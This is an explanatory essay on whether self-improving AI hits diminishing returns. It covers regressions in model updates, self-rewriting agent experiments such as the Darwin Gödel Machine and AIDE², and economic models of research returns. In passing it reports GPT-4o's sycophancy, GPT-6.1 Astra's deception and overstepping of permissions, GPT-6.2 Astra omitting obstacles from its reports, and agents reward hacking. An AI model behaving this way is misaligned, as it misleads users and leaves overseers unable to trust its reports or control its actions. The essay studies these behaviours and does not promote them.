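In the studies described earlier, roughly 15% to 40% of repairs to ordinary code went wrong. But a language model's abilities depend mostly on its weights, which nobody repairs line by line. So the engineering argument's first premise, that changes create bugs and regressions, needs separate evidence for trained models.

### Many abilities, one set of weights

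An online shop's delivery code and search code are usually in separate files, but a neural network isn't divided this way. A language model uses many of the same weights to answer a chemistry question as it does to translate a poem. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, but developers don't usually assign those parts to subjects.

Training for one ability can alter another. Suppose two tasks share a single weight, w. The error is (w − 1)² on task A and (w − 2)² on task B. Training on A alone moves the weight to 1. If the developer then trains on B alone, the weight moves to 2, and the error on A rises from 0 to 1. Training on both tasks together would move the weight to 1.5, with an error of 0.25 on each. If each task had its own weight, the network could do both perfectly.

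*Catastrophic forgetting* is the severe loss of an earlier ability when a network trains on something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. They trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number 1, such as 1 + 4, and then on 17 involving the number 2. After one round of training on the new problems, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly.

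Developers usually limit forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data. This takes extra computation, and they need to know which abilities to protect.

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. Two 2025 studies, one by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues and the other by Howard Chen and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on answers from another source. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, so its behaviour tends to change less. Sheng and Lu (2026) point out in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* that the two groups disagree about how well the size of that change predicts forgetting.

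### Gains and losses behind an average

An update can raise a model's average score and still make some of its answers worse. A *negative flip* is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose a company tests two versions of a model on the same 1,000 cases:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 770 | 30 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 150 | 200 |
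| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

Accuracy on the 1,000 cases rises from 80% to 82%, because the new model corrects 50 of the old model's mistakes and makes 30 new ones. The same rise could come from correcting 20 mistakes and making no new ones, or from correcting 200 and making 180, so the two accuracy figures can't show how many customers will encounter a new mistake. Researchers measure the 30 new mistakes, called negative flips, either as a share of all cases (3%) or as a share of the cases the old model got right (3.75%).

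In a study of negative flips in image recognition, *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images, but they differed on 10.4%. If half of those differences went each way, replacing one network with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of the images, so some negative flips come from retraining itself.

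Yan and colleagues also reduced negative flips by penalising the new network for departing from the old one's outputs, with a heavier penalty where the old network was right. In one test, negative flips fell from 6.44% of images to 2.35%, while the new network's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. However, the old network's error rate was 30.24%, so this test shows that developers can preserve more of the old network's correct answers with little loss of accuracy when the new network is no better. Preserving them during a large improvement may be harder.

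### What language models lose in an update

Sheng and Lu measured negative flips in five updates to openly available language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, testing each update on six benchmarks. Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but all 30 had negative flips. The table gives some examples, with losses as a share of the old model's right answers.

| Update | Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Old model's right answers | Number lost |
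|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MBPP (short programs) | +2.2 | 257 | 26 (10.1%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | GSM8K | +12.7 | 559 | 132 (23.6%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 | 449 | 248 (55.2%) |

Lucky guesses could explain many of the losses in the first row. The test used 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, most with ten options. If Qwen2.5 guessed at random on every question it couldn't solve, about 195 of its 1,245 right answers were lucky. A new model that also guessed on those 195 questions would get about 175 wrong, almost half of the 365 losses. Consistent with this, Sheng and Lu found that negative flips in multiple-choice tests were concentrated among answers in which the old model had little confidence.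 The link was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming.

These models are also much smaller than today's leading ones, and the researchers switched off Qwen3's reasoning. The results show that negative flips are common, but the measured rates are a poor guide to the rates in the best current models.

Negative flips could produce diminishing returns, because a more accurate model has more right answers to lose and fewer mistakes to correct. Let a be a model's accuracy, g the share of its wrong answers that an update corrects, and l the share of its right answers that the update loses. Accuracy stops rising when the gains equal the losses, g(1 − a) = la, which gives

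a = g/(g + l)

In the example of 1,000 cases, g is 25% and l is 3.75%. If both stayed the same, the next update would gain 45 cases and lose about 31, and accuracy would eventually level off at 87%.

But l doesn't seem to stay the same. Across the five updates on GSM8K, the more accurate the new model was, the smaller the share of right answers it lost. The loss was 23.6% for a new model that scored about 55%, and 2.6% for one that scored about 94%. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that makes few mistakes can't have many negative flips, but it still means the ceiling in the formula can rise as models improve.

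### Dependencies outside the weights

D. Sculley and colleagues at Google gave an influential early account of the problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), summing it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model estimates house prices from floor area and the number of rooms. Larger houses have more rooms, so the two inputs overlap and training divides the credit between them. If a surveyor starts to measure floor area more accurately, the best weight for the number of rooms changes too.

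Other systems may also depend on a model's mistakes. For example, one model might overestimate delivery times by a day, and another team might train a second model that learns to subtract a day. If someone then corrects the first model, customers receive estimates that are a day too short. Sculley and colleagues drew on their experience with large systems and did not measure how often this happens.

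Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, applied a similar point to self-improving AI. A program for one task has clearly improved if it gives the same results in half the time. General-purpose software may get better in one area and worse in another, which makes it hard to claim that the new version is an improvement. He suggested intelligence tests designed for machines, but any overall score requires deciding how much each ability counts. If an update adds 5 points in mathematics and removes 3 in law, a physicist and a solicitor could reasonably disagree about whether to install it.

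### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, four days after it started releasing it. The new version was sycophantic, in that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. This update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour agreeable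 answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The results of its automatic tests generally looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model.

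The programmer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to the report that engineers write after a service fails, except that this fault was "an AI personality bug". It was a regression in the ordinary sense, since the previous version had behaved acceptably. On OpenAI's explanation, though, it differed from catastrophic forgetting. Training made highly rewarded answers more likely, as intended, but the combined rewards favoured the wrong answers. Parts of the training method conflicted, much like the shop's two individually sensible discounts that added up to 110%.

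### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what it had permission to do, without asking first.

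According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model was also less prone to "laziness" when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to choose between making it more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. Persistence and such actions may be connected, because training that rewards a model for finishing hard tasks could also reward it for carrying on when it should stop and ask. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything regarding safety and alignment involves a trade-off.

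OpenAI planned to keep the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra and give it more reinforcement learning for later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after deciding to shelve GPT-6.1. That interval doesn't show how long the problems took to fix because, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports, OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems over an incident involving a different model.

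The new version still got worse in some ways. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also found that the model was worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, and adjusted which requests it refuses.

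### When abilities improve together

Sharing weights can also help. A model that learns grammar from French novels can use some of it to process French contracts. Researchers call this *positive transfer*.

In 2021, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google trained a language model with 137 billion weights on more than 60 sets of language tasks phrased as instructions, then tested it on kinds of task they had left out. It did better than the same model without this training and beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Training on more kinds of task improved the results on unseen ones. However, the same training made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at unseen tasks. The researchers suggested that the training tasks had used up the small models' capacity, much as two tasks conflict when they share a weight.

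Another Google team found a similar pattern in 2019, when it trained one network to translate between English and 102 other languages. Translation improved for languages with little training data and got worse for those with the most, but larger networks reduced the losses. Abilities may therefore conflict less in larger models, whereas the growth of interactions in ordinary programs would lead one to expect more conflict.

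Successive general-purpose models have also improved on most benchmarks at once, as in 29 of Sheng and Lu's 30 comparisons. They can even improve on goals that usually conflict. A model can easily avoid helping with dangerous requests by refusing harmless ones too, but OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Astra was also better at operating software, scoring 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark against Sol's 65.7%, according to OpenAI figures reported by InfoQ (2026).

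This record looks somewhat better than it should, because companies choose which models to release, and GPT-6.1 Astra was never released. Developers also watch the benchmarks closely, so regressions are more likely to persist in behaviour that nobody measures, as sycophancy did in 2025. But scores would be unlikely to rise so broadly if each new ability in a trained model damaged the others as much as it helped.

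### Rolling back and finding the cause

A company can undo a bad update to a model by restoring the old weights. OpenAI took about 24 hours to do this for GPT-4o, and most of the work was keeping the service stable. It had already reduced the problem the night before by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. Undoing a change to an ordinary program can be harder if the program has since altered its stored data, as when the shop converted its prices from pence to pounds.

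Restoring the old weights also removes every improvement in the update. In ordinary code, a developer can often reverse one faulty change and keep the rest. The developer can find that change by repeatedly halving the history of changes, which takes only ten tests for about a thousand changes. In a trained model, the effects of different changes are mixed together in the weights. To find which of ten changes to the training method caused a problem, a company might have to train ten more models, each leaving out one change. If a pair of changes caused the problem, there are 45 pairs to consider.

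It is also hard to predict which answers an update will damage. Sheng and Lu tried several warning signs, such as the new model's low confidence in its answer, and found that none worked best for every task and update. They then tested a system that sends the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. When Qwen2.5 replaced Qwen2, sending back the school mathematics problems on which the new model was least confident repaired 40% of the negative flips. But it also introduced errors, because the new model was right on some of those problems and the old one was wrong. Only one of the three updates tested showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

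Developers can avoid some of these problems by adding a feature outside the model's weights. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a system that lets a model decline questions about images when it can't answer them. The system adds a threshold that determines when to replace an answer with a refusal, rather than training a new answering model. It can do damage only by withholding a right answer, and developers can count how often that happens on held-out images before they set the threshold.

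Regressions also need not build up in a model's weights as they do in an old program. A company that trains a new model from scratch doesn't reuse the old weights, whereas the programmers of OS/360 had to extend code that was already entangled. But the company usually keeps much of its training data, reward signals and training code. These can become entangled over many versions, and the GPT-4o update went wrong in this part of the system.

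## What happened when AI systems rewrote their own code

Training a large model costs too much to repeat for hundreds of experimental changes, so researchers who study self-improvement usually keep the model's weights fixed and let an agent rewrite its harness. The agent proposes a change to its own code, and a program tests the changed version and keeps or discards it. The next change starts from a version that was kept.

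### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber described a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites. It would make a change only after proving that switching now would serve its goal better than leaving the code alone. The proof would start from axioms describing the machine's hardware, its original code, its surroundings and the goal.

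Schmidhuber claimed that such a machine has no local optima. If it leaves its code alone, it keeps searching for other changes, so the proof must show that making a change now is better than waiting for a better one. In the earlier web server example, the machine would not turn on caching for a quick gain if this would prevent it from reaching the much faster design with all three settings on.

The Gödel machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. As Schmidhuber acknowledged, the machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove with its axioms, time and memory. In practice, this rules out nearly all improvements. For example, a new testing tool may help or confuse an agent, depending on its model's training and its task, and nobody knows how to derive the answer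 from axioms. Current systems use tests instead, so luck and gaps in the tests can mislead them, and they can get stuck.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with scores on coding benchmarks. The system started with a simple agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, it chose an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants but giving every agent some chance. A language model usually read the log of a task that the chosen agent had failed and proposed a general improvement, which the agent then made to its own code. Any new version that could still edit code joined the archive.

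The best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Useful changes included editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and making several attempts at a task before picking one.

Some of the gains carried over to other settings. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. The agent developed on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20%. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%.

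Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system. In one, the starting agent made all the changes, so the agent doing the editing never improved, and the best SWE-bench score was 39%. The other version kept no archive and always edited the latest working agent. Its best score was 23%.

The run without an archive replaced each agent with its successor even when the successor scored lower, so it lacked selection as well as an archive. The result shows that discarding bad changes matters, but it does not show how much an archive adds beyond keeping the better agent at each step.

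### Whether failures guide the changes

In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) used the public logs of these runs to test whether the failed task influenced the change. The system had picked each task at random from those the agent had failed. If the log of that failure guided the change, the new version should solve that task more often than the others the agent had failed.

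The changes showed no advantage in repairing the tasks that had prompted them. Of 145 changes, 12 repaired the task that had prompted them, compared with the 16.4 expected if the choice of task had made no difference. The test had about a 90% chance of detecting an advantage of 8 percentage points. The logs could still be useful, because a change that helped with all failures equally would show no advantage. The language model also had instructions to propose general improvements, and the agent that made the change never saw the failed task.

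A typical change repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6. Rong He simulated runs in which changes had no effect on average but varied as much as the real ones. Some changes still help by chance, and a system that builds on those can keep improving. The median best score in these simulations was 51%, close to the actual 50%. The simulation's settings came from the same runs, so the result shows only that selection could have produced the rise by itself.

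The simulations also show how much luck affects a single run. The middle 90% of simulated runs reached between 37% and 65% with the full system, and between 31% and 59% when the starting agent made all the changes. Zhang and colleagues ran each version once on SWE-bench, so the difference between 50% and 39% could be due to chance.

In a separate experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, revised its own written instructions after seeing a question it had failed and the right answer. Its revisions fixed that question 52% of the time and its other failures 27% of the time, so the feedback did guide the change in this case. But the overall score fell by 19 points on average, largely because many revisions damaged a line about the length and format of answers.

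Revisions helped when many failures had the same cause. When the instructions contained deliberately planted faulty rules, such as one to round results to the nearest ten, the average revision raised the score by 5.4 points. A follow-up used held-out questions and an answer format that the model could not change. In that test, eight rounds of revision gained 13 to 15 points by removing a planted rule, but almost nothing when the instructions had no planted fault.

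These results suggest one way returns can diminish. Early changes can remove a fault that causes many failures. Later, each failure may have its own cause, so a change fixes one task but could break any that already work. As the agent improves, a change can break more working tasks, as with updates to trained models. The experiment used small models and artificial faults, so it illustrates this process but does not measure it in large systems.

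### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent that does well on a benchmark may be a poor starting point for further changes. Suppose agent A scores 50% and none of its descendants does better, while agent B scores 40% and one of its descendants reaches 60%. A system that chooses by score would work on A. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this problem. It chooses the next agent to change using the performance of each agent and all its descendants (*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, 2026).

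Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could imitate a Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate it from the descendants it has already built and tested.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, higher-scoring agents tended to produce higher-scoring children. A 10-point difference between two parents predicted a difference of about 6.5 points between their children. But higher-scoring parents did not produce larger improvements over their own scores.

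### How AIDE² works

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, report the most detailed experiment so far. Their company, Weco AI, builds research agents, which repeatedly edit a program to improve a measurable result, such as the accuracy of a model the program trains. Their system, AIDE², uses one research agent to improve the code of another.

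In the inner loop, an agent works on a set of research tasks, with a fixed dollar budget for each, and submits one solution per task. The tasks cover training machine learning models, solving combinatorial puzzles and improving the harnesses of other agents. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of earlier versions of the first agent and rewrites the best one. The new version then attempts all the tasks and replaces the best version only if its grade is higher.

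The inner agent gets one set of scores while it works, but each version is graded on separate held-out data, so a version that exploits the visible scores is less likely to be accepted. About a quarter of the rejected versions that received a grade had beaten the best version on the visible scores but not on the held-out ones.

Testing a version cost much more than writing it, so Srikanth and colleagues used an expensive model, Claude Opus 4.7, for the outer agent and a cheaper one, Gemini 3 Flash, for the versions under test.

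The outer agent was Weco's own production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years. It improved the agent it was revising but stayed the same itself throughout the main run, so the run did not complete the loop in which each improvement helps to produce the next.

### Seven accepted rewrites

The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 proposals. The system accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

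Some acceptances would occur even if the system learned nothing. Srikanth and colleagues do not report a comparison with chance, but their published counts are enough to make one. Suppose the grades of the starting agent and the 99 proposals were 100 independent draws from one distribution. By the formula for record highs, the expected number of new records after the first draw would be

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

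Chance alone would produce seven or more acceptances in about 11% of such runs. If the other two runs were equally long, chance would produce about 12.6 acceptances across all three, and the actual total was 13. Proposals that crashed received no grade, so the real number of draws was smaller, but this makes little difference because even 70 draws would produce about 3.8 new records by chance.

The timing is slightly better evidence of progress. If the records were due to chance, most would come at the start and about two would come after step 10, but this run had five after that point. However, the accepted rewrites raised the grade by only 0.011 each on average, and Srikanth and colleagues consider differences of 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the variation between repeated runs, so one or more of the seven may have been accepted by luck. Such a version also does lasting harm, because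 later rewrites start from it and better versions may fail to beat its grade.

### Results on held-out tasks

Stronger evidence comes from four benchmarks that played no part in choosing the rewrites. Higher scores are better on all of them.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Weco's production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
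| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

Both improved agents beat the starting agent on every benchmark. The scores came from new tasks, so lucky grades during the run cannot explain the improvement. The weather result is the most surprising because nothing in the original tasks resembled weather forecasting, but it comes from a single task with three attempts per agent.

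The comparison with Weco's production agent is less clear. The improved agents did much better than it on ALE-Bench, but the production agent did no better there than the simple starting agent. On FML-Bench, the three strongest agents performed almost equally well.

Most of the improvement had come by step 47. The first five accepted rewrites added 177 points on ALE-Bench. The last two added 77 and made no clear difference on the other three benchmarks. This is consistent with diminishing returns, although a single run of 99 proposals cannot establish a trend.

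The starting agent also left obvious room for improvement. Srikanth and colleagues had stripped it down from an older agent, and it put its full history into most of its prompts. The prompts sometimes grew past the model's limit, and in a test with a larger budget this cut short 48 of the agent's ALE-Bench runs. In that test, the improved harness with Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858, while the starting harness with the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796. But on MLE-Bench, the improved harness gave Claude Fable 5 no clear advantage.

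### What the rewrites changed

The starting agent searched greedily. It took its highest-scoring solution and tried to improve it, so nearly all its later solutions descended from one early draft. The agent from step 85 divided its attempts among five strategies, including cautious edits, aggressive rewrites and combinations of several methods. It favoured strategies that had worked well but kept trying the others. Every five steps, it also developed the best solution so far with a different strategy, so it could try something new without losing its progress.

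The new agent reads a short summary instead of the full history, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter by the end of a run. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget pays for more attempts. If at least 15% of its solutions crash, the agent adds recent error messages to the prompt.

The system tried other proposals that sounded equally sensible but lowered the grade: keeping several separate populations of solutions, restarting when progress stalled, and combining solutions by majority vote. Voting used up money that could have paid for more attempts.

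The final agent includes a patch that prevents one task's scoring script from crashing on every test case when a single case fails. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the fault instead of exploiting it, but part of the rise in the grade may come from this patch and not from better research.

The improved agents were also less prone to reward hacking. On 38 graphics-chip coding tests like those described earlier, Srikanth and colleagues found that the rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85. The second drop was only three cases, so it could be due to chance.

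The final agent is hard to understand. Srikanth and colleagues cannot tell which of its parts improve performance and which are left over from earlier steps. One rule, meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution with a lucky score, never changed its choice in the held-out runs. Unneeded parts like this make the agent harder to add to a product.

### Whether a better agent makes better improvements

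For returns to accelerate, an improved agent must be better at improving agents than the agent that produced it. Srikanth and colleagues call a comparison of the two an ignition test. They ran the outer loop with either the agent from step 47 or Weco's production agent. Each started by rewriting the step-47 agent and completed three runs of 50 steps.

The average final grades were 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The step-47 agent came close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40, so the step-47 agent may have worked faster. Srikanth and colleagues regard the test as inconclusive because each agent had only three runs and the results differed widely between runs. They say a definitive test would cost too much because it would need more runs and a full set of held-out tests for each final agent.

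Both averages are also close to 0.778, the grade the main run had reached by step 85. The system may have been running out of improvements that these tasks could measure, in which case even a much better outer agent would have had little chance of scoring noticeably higher.

### Choosing changes without running tasks

Because testing is so expensive, Ren, Rong and colleagues tried to do without benchmark tasks during self-improvement (*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, 2026). In each round, their system, ELITE, proposes seven changes and applies each one to a separate copy of the same parent agent. A language model then reads the code of the resulting versions, identifies the compatible changes and combines them in one new agent. Automatic checks confirm only that the agent runs and can use its tools.

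Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. All three systems used the same starting agent and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each score is the average of three runs.

| | Starting agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
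| Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Task runs used during self-improvement | – | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Hours | – | 43 | 16 | 5 |

The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines selected agents using the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks reported in the table. They gained 27 to 28 points on those tasks but almost nothing on the other two benchmarks, which suggests that much of the improvement was specific to the tasks used for selection. ELITE never used those tasks, so all three of its scores are held-out results.

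In another test, Ren and colleagues had ELITE choose the best of its seven versions by score instead of combining them. The final agent did better on SWE-bench Pro, at 91.7%, but worse on the other two benchmarks. This was a single run, but its result fits the same explanation.

ELITE depends on the model being able to judge a change by reading it, and on most proposed changes being helpful. In the one step that Ren and colleagues examined closely, the starting agent scored 60%. Six of the seven new versions scored between 77% and 83%, and the seventh scored 3.3%. ELITE did not have these scores, yet the combined agent reached 81.7%. The starting agent may have had a few faults that many different changes could remove, and a more polished agent might have fewer of them.

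Returns diminished sharply in that run. The first accepted agent raised the score by 21.7 points. The next four together added 5 points, though the score fell twice along the way. The first agent removed more than half of the failures, and the next four removed about a quarter of those left.

Another run followed a different pattern, with most of the improvement coming after the first accepted change. ELITE improved mini-swe-agent, an established coding agent, using Claude Opus 5.5. The score on the 60 tasks rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after one accepted change, 80.0% after three and 83.3% after six. The first gain was a single task, so the early pace is uncertain.

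### When the set of possible changes is fixed

A mathematical argument in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) suggests that such gains must eventually shrink if an agent's score cannot exceed 100%. An agent that starts at 60% and gains at least one point a round can continue for at most 40 rounds. Its gains must therefore eventually fall below one point, and the same reasoning applies to any other fixed amount.

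This follows from the choice of scale. A score with no upper limit, such as the length of task an agent can complete, might keep rising at a steady rate. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues recognise that the result depends mostly on assuming a maximum.

An agent that can reach only a fixed set of designs can do no better than the best of them. But an agent that rewrites its harness may raise that limit by making new designs reachable. For example, it could write a tool that tests one part of a program in isolation, which would let it check repairs it could not check before.

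Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume, without proof, that changes to the harness can enlarge the set of reachable designs while the weights stay fixed, and that any given set of weights has a limit no harness can overcome. If both are true, an agent with fixed weights might improve at a steady or even rising pace for some time, but would eventually need new weights to keep improving.

The evidence is inconclusive. When an agent repeatedly revised its solutions to 55 real software problems, each round helped less, but the remaining unsolved problems were also fewer and harder. In 401 development sessions with AI agents, programmers and agents changed less code with each successive commit (a saved set of changes), but the same pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a better experiment, which they have not run, that would keep the model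 fixed, add tools to the harness one at a time, and measure how many problems the agent could solve at least once in many attempts.

The results with AIDE² suggest that a model's limit can be far above its current performance, since a better harness let Gemini 3 Flash outperform a much stronger model on ALE-Bench. None of the experiments ran long enough to show where that limit is.

### Bugs, testing and local optima in self-rewriting agents

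The engineering argument's first premise, that changes create bugs, applies to these systems. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, only 49% of attempts produced a working agent. When Ren and colleagues removed ELITE's automatic checks, its average score across the three benchmarks ended at 52%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

Changes became less likely to break the agent as the Darwin Gödel Machine's run went on. The share of attempts that produced a working agent rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. When the starting agent made all the changes, the share fell from 42% to 23%. The rewritten agents therefore became harder for the original agent to edit, but they remained able to edit themselves. This bears on the missing premise that difficulty grows faster than the ability to deal with it. However, the advantage was limited to avoiding breakage. Among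 the working agents, the average change in score got worse by about 2 points every ten generations.

Most of the cost of AIDE² came from testing. The second premise attributes this kind of cost to a program's growing complexity, but AIDE² had to run every version on many tasks, several times each, to tell a small improvement from luck. Smaller improvements need more trials, so the amount of testing would rise even if the agent's code stayed simple. ELITE avoided these repeated trials during self-improvement, but it kept two versions that were worse than their predecessors, and Ren and colleagues needed benchmark tasks to find this out.

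The evidence on local optima is mixed. Two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. A hill climber would have discarded them, but the system tested each version only once, so the lower scores may have been due to chance. The outer loop of AIDE² was a hill climber that always rewrote the best version so far, and it still found improvements at steps 63 and 85. This was possible partly because its steps were large. A language model can replace an agent's whole search method in one rewrite, reaching designs that would otherwise take many small edits.

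## Whether research returns fall fast enough to stop acceleration

The ignition test with AIDE² did not settle whether a better agent makes better improvements. Economists approach the same question with a model in which ideas get harder to find while research effort grows. The engineering argument needs, but does not supply, the premise that difficulty grows faster than the ability to deal with it. The economists' model expresses that premise as a comparison of two numbers.

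### A model with two exponents

Let A be the level of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much useful work. Let R be the research effort that goes into improving it, and suppose that

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

The growth rate is proportional, such as 5% a month, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to parallel work. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.6, they progress only 1.5 times as fast because some of their work overlaps. The exponent β measures how quickly problems get harder as A grows. If β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate a team of fixed size can achieve.

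With a fixed research effort, any β above zero makes growth slow down. But if AI systems do the research, better software also means more research effort. If R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth then accelerates when

r = λ/β

is greater than 1, and slows when r is less than 1. Researchers can estimate r, the returns to research, from past data, because it is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

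The table shows how long successive doublings take if λ = 1 and the first takes 30 days.

| Doubling | Days when r = 0.7 | Days when r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 40 | 27 |
| Third | 54 | 24 |
| Fourth | 73 | 21 |
| Fifth | 98 | 19 |
| Tenth | 435 | 11 |

Returns diminish in both columns. Each doubling takes 2.7 times as much research as the one before when r = 0.7, and 1.8 times as much when r = 1.2. The research workforce doubles each time, so each doubling takes longer than the last when r = 0.7 and less time when r = 1.2. Ten doublings, a 1,024-fold improvement, take about four and a half years when r = 0.7 and about six months when r = 1.2.

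Slowing growth can still be fast. When r = 0.7, software improves 32-fold in the first ten months. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this point with a similar example in a March 2025 Forethought report. When r = 1.2, the formula gives infinitely good software after about 275 days. Fixed hardware limits how good software can get, so r must fall before then.

A value of r slightly above 1 also matters less if λ is small. With λ = 0.3, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before if r = 1.2, and about 9% more if r = 0.7. Over the first few doublings, the starting speed therefore matters more than whether r is above or below 1.

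### Falling research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues divided the growth rate of various technologies by the number of researchers working on them. This ratio, research productivity, fell in almost every case they studied. Across the American economy, it halved about every 13 years. The chip industry needed 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of components on a chip every two years.

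The chip figures imply a high r, even though they seem to support the engineering argument. Chip density doubled about 21 times over that period while research effort doubled about four times, so r was about 5. If chips had done their own research, in amounts proportional to their density, progress would have accelerated despite the 18-fold fall in research productivity. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an r of about a third. Research productivity can therefore fall whether or not progress accelerates, so forecasting AI progress requires the value of r for AI software.

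### Estimates for software

Forethought's March report collects estimates of r that Epoch AI made for five kinds of software:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of planning and scheduling) | 1.1 |
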